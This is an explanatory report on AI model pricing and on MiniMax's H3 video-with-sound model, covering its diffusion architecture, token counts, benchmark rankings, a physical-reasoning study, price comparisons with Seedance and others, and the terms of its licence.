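V4-Pro costs about four times as much as V4.1 Flash for the same tokens. In September, DeepSeek decided to keep the larger model, V4-Pro, in service and did not change its price.

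### Prices in December 2026

DeepSeek's September prices appear to still apply in December. According to Yotta Labs, the company kept them when it updated V4.1 Flash on October 17. An OpenRouter listing from November 26, reproduced in overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026), shows the same off-peak input and output prices. On that basis, the example session with V4.1 Flash still costs $0.09 off-peak and $0.18 at peak.

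OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, released on September 22, costs $0.10 for input, $0.01 for cache hits and $0.50 for output, which brings the example session to just under $0.10. V4.1 Flash is slightly cheaper for that session outside peak hours and much more expensive during them. Even off-peak, it is cheaper only if at least 91% of the input hits the cache, assuming both models use the same number of tokens. A chatbot that handles many short, unrelated questions would probably fall below that level. 钛媒体's *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代* reports that DeepSeek's Chinese rivals also differ most on the price of cached input, since the other prices of their Flash models are now similar.

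V4-Flash-0731 itself is available through OpenRouter, where prices can change from day to day. On December 4, input cost $0.045, down from $0.13 the day before, and output cost $0.27, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). Other hosts' prices are the more likely cause of the drop because DeepSeek stopped serving the model in September, though the article attributes the change to DeepSeek. Without cache discounts, the example session would have cost $0.54 on December 3 and $0.20 on December 4.

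The discount for cache hits can matter more than the listed price. In October, Yotta Labs offered V4-Flash at a flat $0.33 for input and $0.99 for output, with no peak hours and "no cache tiers to manage". The flat rate makes the bill easier to predict, but the example session would cost $1.40, nearly 16 times as much as on V4.1 Flash off-peak. A customer who sends each text only once would pay about twice V4.1 Flash's off-peak price, or roughly the same as its peak price.

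Caches also don't carry over between hosts. If a service sends an agent's successive requests to different companies, each has to process the history from the beginning and may charge the full input price for it. Anyone running long sessions through such a service should specify the host as well as the model, then check the number of cache hits on the first bill.

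## How MiniMax H3 generates video with sound

H3 uses diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture and its soundtrack remain. It works on every moment of a video at once, whereas V4-Flash writes an answer one token at a time, from beginning to end.

The complete system has three modules. H3-Context-IR rewrites the customer's request as a detailed description. H3-Base uses that description to generate a video with sound at 768p (768 pixels on the shorter side). H3-Regenerate-2K then produces a sharper version of that video.

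### From noise to video

A 15-second video at 1344×768 pixels and 24 frames per second consists of more than a billion numbers, three for each pixel in each frame. Running a large network on all of them dozens of times would take far too much computation, so H3 works on a compressed version of the video, whose numbers are called latents. A decoder turns the finished latents back into pixels and sound.

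H3 uses a form of diffusion called flow matching, according to AMD, which adapted the model to its own chips. In training, the company compresses a real clip and mixes its latents with random noise. In the standard version of the method, the mixture is:

x = (1 − t) · c + t · n

Here *c* is the clean latent, *n* is the noise and *t* is the share of noise, from 0 to 1. The network receives *x* and *t* and learns to predict the velocity, *n* − *c*, which points from the clean latent towards the noise. To generate a video, the software follows the velocity backwards.

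Suppose one latent number is 3 in the clean clip and the noise is −1. At t = 0.5, the mixture is 1 and the velocity is −4. Stepping back to t = 0 gives 1 − 0.5 × (−4) = 3, the clean value.

The network works in small steps because it can't predict the finished video accurately in one jump. Many different videos could lie behind the same noisy mixture, and the network's best guess is an average of them, which would look blurry. After a small step, the mixture contains less noise and fewer videos fit it, so the next prediction can be more specific. H3's default schedule has 50 noise levels and runs the network 49 times, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-H3*. The early runs settle the layout and motion, and the later ones add fine detail.

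Diffusion models tend to follow their instructions too loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance (CFG), which runs the network twice at each step, once with the description and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

v = v₀ + w · (v₁ − v₀)

v₁ is the prediction with the description, v₀ the prediction without it, and a *w* above 1 pushes the video closer to what the customer asked for. MiniMax trained the released version of H3 to produce the guided prediction directly. This halves the work, from 98 runs per video to 49.

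### What H3-Context-IR does to a request

A customer might send one sentence, two photographs and a voice recording, but H3-Base needs a longer text that describes each shot and explains what each file is for. H3-Context-IR writes that text using several models on MiniMax's servers.

MiniMax's model card includes some finished descriptions. One, for a ten-second scene on the bridge of a starship, runs to about 400 words in three parts. The longest part describes two shots, including the camera movement, the captain's clothes and a cut at 4.5 seconds. The other two describe the sounds within the scene and the background music. Producing the description took 5,650 input tokens and 2,915 output tokens, so most of the output must have been intermediate work. The description of an eight-second scene that starts from a customer's image took 22,822 tokens in total.

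When a request includes reference files, the description also labels them and defines how they relate. In another example, "Subject 1" is a young man holding a black lamb in "Video 1". One audio file is the video's existing soundtrack, and another is a sample of the voice he should have. The description classifies the job as a mix of video editing, audio reference and audio reuse.

H3-Context-IR may also add details the customer left out, as long as they fit the customer's apparent intention. If an unrequested object appears in a video, the first place to look for it is the description, which the API returns in full.

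### Encoding the inputs

H3-Base turns its inputs into numbers in several ways. For text, it uses the output of the 50th layer of Qwen3-VL-32B, an Alibaba model that processes both language and pictures. This output consists of lists of numbers that carry much of the text's meaning, so MiniMax did not have to teach its own model language from scratch.

Images and video clips also go through Qwen, as well as through H3's visual compressor. Qwen's output represents what a picture shows, while the compressor preserves the picture's exact appearance. Audio goes only through an audio compressor, so any explanation of what a recording contains has to come from the written description. This is one reason H3-Context-IR matters.

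The visual compressor is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn to shrink data and restore it. It reduces the height and width of a video by a factor of 16 and the number of frames by a factor of 4. Each block of 16×16 pixels over four frames goes from 3,072 numbers to 24, a 128-fold reduction. H3 then joins four neighbouring blocks into one token, which covers 32×32 pixels over four frames with 96 numbers.

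MiniMax designed the latents to be both accurate and easy for a generative model to learn, since the smallest possible code might have no pattern that another network could pick up. After training the encoder, MiniMax trained a new decoder that needs less compute and restores the picture better.

The audio compressor processes the left and right channels separately. It turns each channel's 32,000 samples per second into 40 tokens per second, so one token covers 800 samples.

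### Counting the tokens

At 1344×768, a compressed frame has 1344/32 = 42 tokens across and 768/32 = 24 down, or 1,008 in total. Fifteen seconds at 24 frames per second is 360 frames, which compression reduces to about 90. The video takes up about 1,008 × 90 = 90,720 tokens, and the sound takes up 600 per channel.

The real number of video tokens is probably nearer 107,000. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Sol-H3*, a study by NVIDIA researchers, that H3 compresses video in separate chunks of 17 frames. Compressors of this type usually keep the first frame of each chunk on its own and merge the rest in fours, which makes five compressed frames per chunk instead of four and a quarter. At that rate, 360 frames become about 106 compressed frames.

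Li and colleagues describe a job with 9,562 tokens on each of four GPUs, or 38,248 in total, which fits the higher count. If it was their usual five-second video of 124 frames, the simple calculation gives 31,248 video tokens and the chunked one gives 37,296. The job's total is about 950 tokens above the chunked figure, which is roughly what sound and text would need.

Reference files can add more tokens than the video being generated. Li and colleagues count about 14,000 tokens for one image and 32,000 for one video clip. H3 accepts up to nine images, which at that rate would add nearly 130,000 tokens.

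H3's generation time grows faster than the video's length because attention compares every token with every other. On one NVIDIA GB200 GPU, Li and colleagues measured generation times of 130 seconds for a 5-second video, 377 seconds for a 10-second video and 747 seconds for a 15-second video, which is nearly six times as long as the 5-second video took.

### One transformer for picture and sound

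All these tokens go into a single sequence, with the text first, then the reference material, the sound and finally the video. A transformer with 50 layers processes the whole sequence at every step and predicts velocities for the sound and the picture together. The layer count in vLLM is 52, perhaps because it includes two small layers that prepare the text. Attention runs across the whole sequence, so the sound of a slamming door can depend on the frames in which the door closes. Each token also carries its position in time, height and width.

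The transformer has 33 billion parameters. Unlike V4-Flash, it does not route tokens to different experts, and it uses the same attention and feed-forward weights for text, picture and sound. Processing differs by token type only where data enters and leaves the network and in a component called adaptive layer normalization (AdaLN).

AdaLN adjusts the network to the amount of noise, because an almost finished picture needs different treatment from nearly pure static. In every layer, it multiplies the tokens' numbers by one set of values and adds another. It computes these values from the noise level alone, separately for each type of token. This calculation uses about 13 billion of H3's parameters, or 260 million per layer.

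Those 13 billion parameters don't have to be in memory when the model runs. The software fixes the noise levels before it starts, so it can calculate every adjustment once and store the results. Li and colleagues replaced 26 gigabytes of weights with a table of about 1.5 gigabytes, which cut the transformer's memory use from 61.7 gigabytes to about 37. This method saves memory but little computation, unlike V4-Flash's mixture of experts. Changing the number of steps requires a new table, and retraining this part of the model requires the original weights.

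Picture and sound also lose their noise at different rates. H3 spaces the noise levels with a setting called flow shift, which is 12 for video and 3 for audio. The usual formula is:

t′ = s · t / (1 + (s − 1) · t)

Here *s* is the shift, *t* falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the steps, and t′ is the noise level the model works at. Halfway through the schedule, the video is still 92% noise and the sound is 75% noise. The video stays above 97% noise for the first 14 of the 49 runs. H3 probably spends so many steps at high noise levels because neighbouring pixels and frames are so similar that the outline of a scene remains detectable under heavy noise.

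### Regenerating the video at 2K

The usual way to enlarge a video is to use a separate network called an upscaler, which receives only the low-resolution version. If the lettering on a bottle is blurred at 768p, the upscaler has to fill in letters that aren't legible in its input.

H3-Regenerate-2K uses the H3 model itself to generate the scene again at the higher resolution from the 768p video, the original description and the reference files. If the customer supplied a photograph of the bottle, the model can recover the lettering from it. However, the new video could differ from the draft in ways the customer did not want.

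It is also expensive. In the common 16:9 format, 2K output is 2560×1440 pixels, which has these effects on a 15-second video, using the simple count of 90 compressed frames:

| | 1344×768 | 2560×1440 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per compressed frame | 42 × 24 = 1,008 | 80 × 45 = 3,600 |
| Video tokens | 90,720 | 324,000 |
| Pairs of video tokens for attention to compare | 8.2 billion | 105 billion |

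The number of tokens rises 3.6-fold and the number of pairs almost 13-fold. *Token2Tile* (Wu, Feng et al., 2026) found that attention takes about 64% of each of H3's steps. If that holds for the ten-second 768p videos in the paper's tests, a step at 2K would take about nine times as long (0.64 × 12.8 + 0.36 × 3.6). These figures leave out the draft. If its 90,720 tokens join the sequence, the number of pairs for a 15-second video rises to about 21 times the 768p figure.

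This also explains why MiniMax worked so hard on compression. The company says its new compressor shortened sequences fourfold, and calls it the key technology behind H3's 2K output.

### Why MiniMax trained all the tasks together

Companies have often built separate models for generating a video from text, animating a photograph, copying a movement or editing a clip. MiniMax argues in its launch post that this separation limited what users could ask for and how well a model could apply its abilities to new tasks. It trained H3 on all of these tasks together, along with generating images and sound, and mixed them as early in training as possible. It also trained H3 on speech, sound effects and music together.

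All the tasks use a written description. H3's captions describe what happens in a clip, as ordinary captions do, but also how the clip relates to its reference material, for instance that the person comes from a picture and the camera movement from another video. If language can express any such relationship, MiniMax does not need a fixed list of tasks, and users can ask for combinations that no one planned.

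MiniMax built dedicated models to write these captions. The models typically used around 100,000 tokens to process a piece of source material and condensed the result to about 4,000. The starship description is much shorter, so the average presumably includes material with more shots and references.

The captions are also why H3-Base needs H3-Context-IR. A model trained on long, carefully ordered descriptions is likely to do worse with a one-line request, because little of its training data resembles one. MiniMax strongly recommends using H3-Context-IR or writing a substitute.

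The mixture of tasks made efficient training harder. Reference material tripled the variance in sequence length, which can leave some processors idle while others finish a long example. MiniMax separated input understanding from video generation, balanced the load on each, and reports nearly 30% more training throughput. MiniMax dropped Hailuo 02's architecture because that design was too complicated for a general-purpose system.

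The argument for joint training is plausible, but the launch post contains no experiment comparing H3 with models trained separately on the same data. MiniMax's best example is the 2K module, which treats enlarging a video as another task with a reference video. The downloadable model is also less unified than the approach MiniMax describes, because it comes as two specialised versions of the transformer, one for text and opening or closing frames and the other for reference files.

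### What can be downloaded

H3-Base is the only one of the three modules that MiniMax has released. The download has these parts, with sizes from vLLM:

| Part | Purpose | Size |
|---|---|---|
| FL2VA transformer | Video from text, with an optional first frame, last frame or both | 66.3 GB |
| Ref2VA transformer | Video from text and reference images, clips or sounds | 66.3 GB |
| Qwen3-VL encoder | Processes text and pictures | 51.5 GB |
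| Video compressor | Converts between pixels and latents | about 10 GB |
| Audio compressor | Converts between sound and latents | about 0.6 GB |

The total is about 195 gigabytes, but most users need only one transformer at a time, which reduces it to about 128. The encoder's size corresponds to roughly 26 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, apparently because the software leaves out the layers after the 50th.

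H3-Context-IR runs only on MiniMax's servers. The company says the system depends on too many hosted models and services to be part of the release, but it has published a guide for people who want to write descriptions themselves or build their own version. H3-Regenerate-2K is also available only as a service. Developers can use both services with their own copy of H3-Base, but this sends their reference files and the draft video to MiniMax. An organisation that runs H3 itself to keep its material private is limited to 768p unless it uses another company's upscaler.

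MiniMax has promised to release the 2K module once it is ready. In August, the answer in the Hugging Face discussion *H3-Regenerate-2K open weights?* was "Still working on it". In late November, vLLM still listed enlargement from 768p as "coming soon".

The full technical report, which MiniMax promised "soon" on July 31, also seems not to have appeared by November. Researchers would normally cite such a report, but *GenAV-1.5M* (2026), a paper on data for generating video with sound, cites the launch post, and *Spark-H3* (Tang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites only the model's download page. Without the report, outsiders have no detailed account of H3's training data, the proportions of the different tasks or the amount of computing power used.

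### Sparse attention and faster versions

MiniMax also withheld H3's sparse attention, an omission that affects everyone who runs the model. Sparse attention, which MiniMax introduced in the last stage of training, skips most comparisons between tokens, much as V4-Flash's indexer does. The August release compares every pair of tokens, and MiniMax said it would publish the sparse version later. The research papers of November still showed no sign of it and relied on methods that other people developed.

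Outside developers went ahead with their own sparse attention implementations. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, published a version in August that also reuses work from one step to the next. In September, a developer called Kijai added sparse attention for H3 to ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and video, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI Adds Core Sparse Attention Node and Comfy Compiler* (2026).

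Both November studies used sparse attention to speed up generation without retraining the model. Tang and colleagues grouped tokens that tend to attend to the same things, computed 10% of the blocks of comparisons exactly and approximated the rest. This made the transformer run 2.49 times as fast on 14.4-second videos. Wu and colleagues selected comparisons separately for each token and made the whole process about 1.5 times as fast. Their videos were shorter, at about ten seconds, and their timing included encoding and decoding, which sparse attention doesn't speed up.

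Both groups found almost no change on VBench, an automatic test of video quality. But the videos differed visibly from those made with full attention, so a user who reruns a job with sparse attention should expect a similar but not identical video of about the same quality.

Sound takes up only 1,200 tokens, compared with more than 90,000 for the picture, so it is easy to damage the sound without affecting a visual score. Li and colleagues saw severe damage to dialogue in the version that scored highest for picture quality. They therefore compute attention exactly for everything that comes before the video in the sequence, including the sound.

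Reducing the number of steps saves more. FastH3, a family of retrained versions of H3, needs only four or eight steps. vLLM reports generating a 15-second video with sound in 10.8 seconds on eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs.

People with a single consumer graphics card have the most to gain. On an RTX 5090, Li and colleagues generated a five-second video in 40 seconds, compared with more than 17 minutes using the original method. In their method, a four-step version of H3 drafts the video with a quarter of the final pixels, an upscaler doubles its height and width, and a different open model, LTX-2.5, adds detail. Because LTX-2.5 produces part of the finished picture, opinions of it don't necessarily apply to H3.

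### The missing undistilled weights

The released weights already have guidance built in, which is convenient for generating videos but a problem for retraining. Developers would normally teach H3 a new visual style by training it on example clips with flow matching. Flow matching trains the model to make the plain prediction, without the exaggeration that guidance adds. This may undo part of the built-in guidance and make the videos follow their descriptions less closely.

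For this reason, muchov asked MiniMax for the earlier weights in a Hugging Face post, *Request for pre-distillation / base H3 weights*, pointing out that outsiders don't know the exact method MiniMax used. The request had no reply by early September, and vLLM's guide from late November still describes only the version with guidance built in.

Making H3 faster is less of a problem, because a faster version can learn from the released model's predictions. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) used 100,000 written prompts to train four-step and eight-step versions for text requests, without any real videos as targets. The new model copies the guidance too, so it isn't lost. Teaching H3 something new requires new examples, and the missing weights would be a better starting point for that.

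## Judging H3's output and price

Most generated videos can't be tested the way V4-Flash's programs can, so evaluators usually show people two videos and ask which one they prefer. Some instead set tasks with a right answer and have people check each result. H3 is at or near the top of most preference rankings, but it failed more than half of the tasks in a detailed study that checked for right answers.

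### Blind votes

Artificial Analysis and Arena, a site where the public compares AI models, both run blind votes on AI-generated videos. Two models get the same written prompt or starting image, and the voter picks one of the two videos without knowing which model made it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Both sites turn the votes into ratings like the Elo scores used for V4-Flash's office work.

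In early August, Artificial Analysis ranked H3 first for video editing, second for text-to-video generation and third for animating an image, The Decoder reported. H3's editing score was 1,130, according to 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026). H3 ranked first on Arena for animating images by August 5, according to 钛媒体.

H3 lost its lead in the video editing ranking within weeks. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 led the ranking in August with 1,189 points from 5,225 votes, according to Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Tops the Video Edit Arena*. Atlas Cloud sells access to Wan 3.0, but the figures come from Artificial Analysis.

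H3 has held up better at animating images. The table below uses Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* for August and its *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* for October, along with two rankings from Arena.

| Date (2026) | Ranking | H3's place | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | Artificial Analysis, image to video with sound | 2 | 1,184 ± 9 | 6,483 |
| Early September | Arena, text to video | 8 | 1,462 ± 10 | 7,648 |
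| Late October | Artificial Analysis, image to video with sound | 1 | 1,140 ± 16 | 4,209 |
| Late October | Arena, image to video | 1 | 1,495 ± 5 | 57,112 |

H3's first place on Artificial Analysis is effectively a tie. It was two points ahead of both Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Max and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, so voters would be expected to choose it over either one about 50.3% of the time. They would choose it over Seedance 2.0, in seventh place and 19 points behind, only about 53% of the time. Artificial Analysis puts H3's possible rank between first and sixth. Arena has far more votes and a narrower margin of error, but H3 leads the next model, from Google, by only seven points there.

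H3's rating on Artificial Analysis fell from 1,184 in August to 1,140 in October, but the two ratings aren't directly comparable. By October, Artificial Analysis had changed the model it fixes at 1,000 points and was counting only votes from evaluators it had vetted. H3's lead over Kling 3.0 Pro, which appears in both rankings, grew from 112 points to 140.

H3's weak result is eighth place for text to video on Arena, 53 points behind the leader. This is partly because several strong competitors had come out since July. H3 may also benefit more than other models from a starting image, because it trained on long descriptions and a short prompt leaves much of the scene unspecified. If Arena sent its prompts without first rewriting them with H3-Context-IR, H3 was at a disadvantage.

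H3 is a much clearer choice for someone who needs downloadable weights. In August, the next-highest-rated open-weight model for animating images with sound was MAGI-2 Preview, 84 points behind H3. With that gap, voters should prefer H3 to MAGI-2 Preview about 62% of the time.

### A scored test and two trials

A vote records which video somebody liked, but not whether the model followed the instructions. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, instead scores models on animating images. In its October 23 results, H3 came first with 71.46, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash had 67.38, Wan 3.0 had 66.63 and Seedance 2.5 had 64.63.

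H3's total is the average of its scores for basic abilities (67.10) and practical applications (75.82). Its lead over Wan 3.0 came entirely from applications, where Wan 3.0 scored only 64.75. Wan 3.0 did slightly better on basic abilities, at 68.51.

H3's lead over Seedance 2.5 may partly reflect refused tasks. Some models refused tasks because of limits on real people's faces, clip length or content, and SuperCLUE scored each refusal as zero. 快科技 doesn't give the number of refusals. If all tasks counted equally and Seedance refused just under 10% of them, its average score on the rest would equal H3's overall score. Scoring refusals as zero is defensible because a refused job is useless to a customer, but it doesn't measure how good Seedance's videos look.

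The day after the launch, 虎嗅's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026) compared the two models on three difficult tasks, using the same prompts and reference material. One task was a continuous shot of a fox entering a natural history museum at midnight and touching a waking tyrannosaur skeleton with its nose. H3 kept the museum consistent and made the film look cinematic, but it left out many of the requested camera movements. Seedance carried out the movements, but the layout of the room became confused.

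The results were similarly split for an advertisement, where H3's version looked more like a finished commercial and Seedance's followed more of the instructions. Both models failed at the third job, which was to produce matching views from several cameras for training robots. 虎嗅 didn't name an overall winner. Its reviewers used Seedance at 720p through a ByteDance creative app, so any difference in sharpness may come from the settings. The handful of clips is also too small a sample to show how often either model makes these mistakes.

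In a 15-second aerial landscape clip, 智东西 found that the mountains, grass and camera movement looked natural, but a temple looked obviously artificial.

### 517 tasks with the answer left out of the prompt

In September, researchers at the National University of Singapore, Fudan University and Tencent gave H3 a harder test, described in *Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The prompts left out a crucial piece of information. H3 had to get it from the accompanying images, video or sound, then generate a video consistent with it.

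In one example, a picture shows three cups made of different materials, and a recording has the sound of one falling off the table. The prompt doesn't identify the cup. If the sound is a metallic clang, the metal cup should fall in the video, and a video where a different cup falls counts as a failure even if it looks beautiful.

The researchers combined existing recordings and images with artificial ones, including clips from Seedance 2.0. They used language models to draft prompts, which experts edited so that the text alone would not reveal the answer. Each case then went through ten rounds of expert review. Three experts judged every finished video separately before comparing their verdicts. They accepted any video that met the requirement, since many videos could be correct.

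H3 succeeded in 217 of the 517 cases, or 42%.

| Material supplied | What H3 had to do | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several views of a scene | Show an action consistently from each view | 200 | 43.5% |
| A picture and a sound | Show the event that caused the sound | 146 | 27.4% |
| The opening of a video | Continue it with a sensible response | 100 | 56.0% |
| A video and a sound or spoken instruction | Continue or correct the video | 71 | 47.9% |

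The gap between 56% and 27% is much too large to be luck with this many cases. But Zhao and colleagues caution that the groups also differ in their prompts and goals, so the difference between understanding video and understanding sound may not explain all of it.

### Where H3 failed

H3's score of 27% on the sound cases is weak evidence that it used the sounds at all. In the example of the cups, a model that ignored the recording and dropped one at random would be right a third of the time, though other cases have different numbers of possible answers, so there is no single guessing rate for the whole group. Nature sounds raised the overall score. H3 succeeded in 12 of the 22 cases that used them, but in only 28 of the other 124, or 23%. Machinery was the hardest category, with six successes in 34.

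Zhao and colleagues show some convincing successes, such as a cabinet that opens after H3 receives the corresponding sound. They also suggest a better check, in which the picture stays the same and only the recording changes. If H3 is using the sound, a different recording should make a different cup fall.

One possible explanation is that H3-Base depends on the written description to interpret a sound. Unless the description explains that a clang means a metal cup, H3-Base has to infer the connection. H3-Context-IR could add that explanation, but it is unclear from the researchers' account of the test procedure whether they used it.

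H3 was better at continuing videos of familiar events. It succeeded in all nine traffic cases, but in only one of six puzzles and one of five cartoons. Traffic cases call for the kind of inference in the researchers' example, where a ball rolls into the road and the car should stop before a child appears, because one may follow. These figures are useful as warnings, but there are too few cases to give precise success rates.

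Most of the multi-view tasks came from robotics. H3 received the first and last frames from cameras on a robot's two wrists and had to generate both views of the action in between, side by side and synchronised. Success ranged from six of eight threading tasks to nine of 27 cleaning tasks. A company that wants synthetic videos for training robots would have to discard more than half of this output and need a reliable way to find the bad clips.

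In some videos, H3 attached a sound to the wrong thing, for example by confusing a cat with a dog. In others, the right objects appeared but the expected action didn't happen, as when a can stayed closed or nobody typed. Skateboards and rolling objects broke the laws of physics, and a Rubik's Cube changed in ways that a real one can't. Objects or movements from earlier in a video also sometimes changed for no reason.

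The 42% doesn't measure how often H3 succeeds on ordinary requests, because a normal user would write that the metal cup falls. It also can't be used to rank H3 against its competitors, since the researchers tested no other model, and it doesn't show whether H3 failed to understand the material or failed to draw the right event. Users are better off stating the answer in the prompt whenever they know it, especially if it depends on a sound.

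### How Seedance 2.5 differs

Seedance 2.5 can generate 30 seconds of video at once, and it accepts much more reference material than H3, according to 每日经济新闻's *大模型“价格战”烧向多模态？* (2026).

| | H3 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest clip | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Reference images | 9 | 30 |
| Reference videos | 3 | 10 |
| Reference sounds | 3 | 10 |
| Weights | Downloadable, without the 2K module | Private |

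These limits matter for a scene with a large cast, many products or one long camera movement. Seedance also lets users specify what should happen at particular times, which is consistent with 虎嗅's finding that it follows camera directions more closely. H3 can start a second clip from the last frame of the first, but one frame doesn't record how fast everything was moving, so the join may be visible. Voters in the blind comparisons like the two models equally, but they are judging shorter clips made from a single image, so their votes don't measure any of these differences.

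### Is H3 a third of the usual price?

At launch, MiniMax charged 0.8 yuan per second of 2K video from H3, or 12 yuan (about $1.70) for a 15-second clip. According to 每日经济新闻, the company said this was a third of the price of comparable flagship models and credited its compressor for the lower price. 雷峰网 described H3 as 70% cheaper than Seedance in the headline *比 Seedance 便宜七成的模型，宣布开源*.

Artificial Analysis lists each developer's price for a minute of video, nominally at 1080p. In August it listed H3 at $7.80. MiniMax's launch price comes to 48 yuan a minute, or about $7, so the $7.80 is probably the international price for 2K. The table compares H3's listed price with the others.

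| Model | Date of price | Price per minute | H3's $7.80 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash | August | $6.00 | 130% |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | August | $8.40 | 93% |
| Wan 2.7 | August | $9.00 | 87% |
| Seedance 2.0, 720p | August | $9.07 | 86% |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | August | $20.16 | 39% |
| Seedance 2.0 | October | $22.45 | 35% |
| Veo 3.1 | August | $24.00 | 33% |
| Seedance 2.5 | October | $34.12 | 23% |

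MiniMax's claim is fair for Google's Veo 3.1 and close for Seedance 2.0, if the October price is for 1080p. It is wrong for the market as a whole, because Gemini Omni Flash was cheaper than H3 and had almost the same rating in August. H3's 2K frames contain 78% more pixels than 1080p frames, so the table somewhat understates what H3 customers get for their money.

The two prices for Seedance 2.0 show how easily such comparisons go wrong. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, and the higher price is about 2.5 times the lower one. H3 costs 14% less than Seedance 2.0 at the 720p price and 65% less at the higher October price.

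H3's listed 2K price is between a fifth and a quarter of Seedance 2.5's, and its listed 768p price of $4.80 a minute is a seventh. These prices don't support another circulating claim, that H3 costs one twelfth as much as Seedance 2.5. For that to be true, H3 would have to cost about $2.84 a minute.

By late October, Artificial Analysis listed FLUX 3 Max at $2.55 a minute for 720p video, roughly half of H3's 768p price, and rated the two models nearly the same. The price of Kling 3.0 Pro had halved since August. H3 was no longer the cheapest of the leading models, though it was still cheap for its quality.

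Other hosts can run H3 because its weights are public. Atlas Cloud has advertised a version called "MiniMax H3 Developer" from $0.02 per second after a 60% discount, or 30 cents for 15 seconds. This is a starting price, so it is worth checking which resolution it covers and whether it includes H3-Context-IR.

The price of a clip also matters less than the price of a usable one. If a share *p* of attempts is good enough, a usable clip costs on average:

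price per attempt / *p*

A 15-second clip costs $1.95 with H3 at 2K and $8.53 with Seedance 2.5. If half of Seedance's clips are usable, each usable clip costs $17.06, and H3 is cheaper if more than about 11.4% of its clips are usable. This comparison excludes the time someone spends watching the failed clips, which could easily cost more than the videos. Seedance may therefore be the better buy for a scene full of exact camera directions.

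### When 768p is enough

The downloadable model's 768p video has about half as many pixels as 1080p video. This is usually enough for storyboards, drafts and clips that people watch on a phone. In October, H3 came first on Artificial Analysis with 768p output and FLUX 3 Max came second with 720p, so voters did not insist on the highest resolution. But Artificial Analysis plans to use 1080p videos in the next version of its silent ranking, where higher resolution may count for more.

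The paid 2K step makes sense for large screens, footage that an editor will crop, or products whose labels have to be readable. It won't reliably fix a bad draft, such as one in which the wrong cup falls.

Users can save money by generating several drafts at 768p and paying to enlarge only the one they choose. They still have to check the enlarged version against the draft, and can't use this method for material that has to stay on their own machines.

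Running H3 locally doesn't always save money. MiniMax charges $1.20 for a 15-second clip at 768p. NVIDIA's researchers needed 747 seconds to generate one on a GB200 GPU with the original method, so renting that GPU would be cheaper only below about $5.80 an hour. The faster versions of H3 raise that threshold considerably, but a user should compare their picture and sound with the original's before relying on the saving.

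## What the licences allow and what safety testing exists

Anyone who runs V4-Flash or H3 on their own machines has to follow the licence that comes with the weights. DeepSeek's licence allows almost anything. MiniMax's excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States, and it restricts videos made with the model as well as the model itself. Neither licence covers the API services, whose customers accept a separate contract with whichever company runs the model.

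### The MIT licence and the H3 Community License

DeepSeek's model card lists V4-Flash-0731 under the MIT licence, a short, standard licence that programmers have used for decades. It lets anyone use, copy, change, distribute and sell the weights, in any country and for any purpose. Anyone who passes on a copy has to include the copyright notice and the licence text. The model comes without a warranty, so users bear the risk if something goes wrong.

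MiniMax wrote its own, much longer licence for H3, the MiniMax H3 Community License. Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License* goes through the licence clause by clause as it stood on August 5. Atlas Cloud sells H3 through an API, so it benefits if running the model locally looks burdensome, but it quotes the most important clauses directly.

| | V4-Flash-0731 | H3, as of August 5 |
|---|---|---|
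| Where people may use it | Anywhere | Outside the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US |
| Commercial use | Free | Written permission needed above $20 million in yearly revenue |
| Credit | Licence notice with every copy | "MiniMax H3" displayed prominently in the interface of a commercial product |
| Outputs | No restrictions | Not for use in the excluded territories or for improving other AI models |
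| Duties of a company offering it to others | Licence notice only | Bind users to the same restrictions, build safeguards against abuse, take reports, suspend repeat offenders |
| Claims by third parties | User's own risk | User's own risk, and the user must also defend MiniMax |
| Governing law | None named | Hong Kong |

H3's licence also restricts the model's outputs. Users may not "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" its videos outside the permitted territory. A studio in Singapore could therefore generate an advertisement lawfully on its own computer but break the licence by showing it in Berlin. Such breaches are hard to avoid online, where people in Paris and Los Angeles can watch a video unless somebody blocks it there.

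The ban on improving other AI models affects robotics companies, which may want to train robots on synthetic videos. On a plain reading, the licence forbids this for anyone who runs the downloaded weights, even in a permitted country.

Companies with revenue of $20 million or more can use H3 commercially with MiniMax's permission, although The Decoder wrote that only companies below that limit may do so.

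MiniMax called H3 "open source" when it published the weights. Under the usual definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, an open-source licence can't exclude groups of people or types of use. The MIT licence meets that condition but H3's licence does not, so "open weights" describes H3 more accurately.

### Why MiniMax excluded four territories

MiniMax explains in its *Q&A About License* why the licence excludes the four territories, although the first question is mistakenly worded as if the licence were "limited to" them. It says the rules for video models are more complex and changing faster than those for text or code, and mentions likenesses of real people, copyright and content safety. The EU has begun to enforce its AI Act, but MiniMax says the practical requirements for video are still taking shape, and it sees similar uncertainty in the UK and South Korea.

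In the discussion of the licence on Hugging Face, MiniMax also wrote that the exclusion of the United States "stems from our ongoing generative video copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios".

The licence for HunyuanVideo, an earlier video model from the Chinese company Tencent, also excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea, according to *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap*. MiniMax adds only the United States to that list, which fits its explanation that it excluded the country because of the lawsuit.

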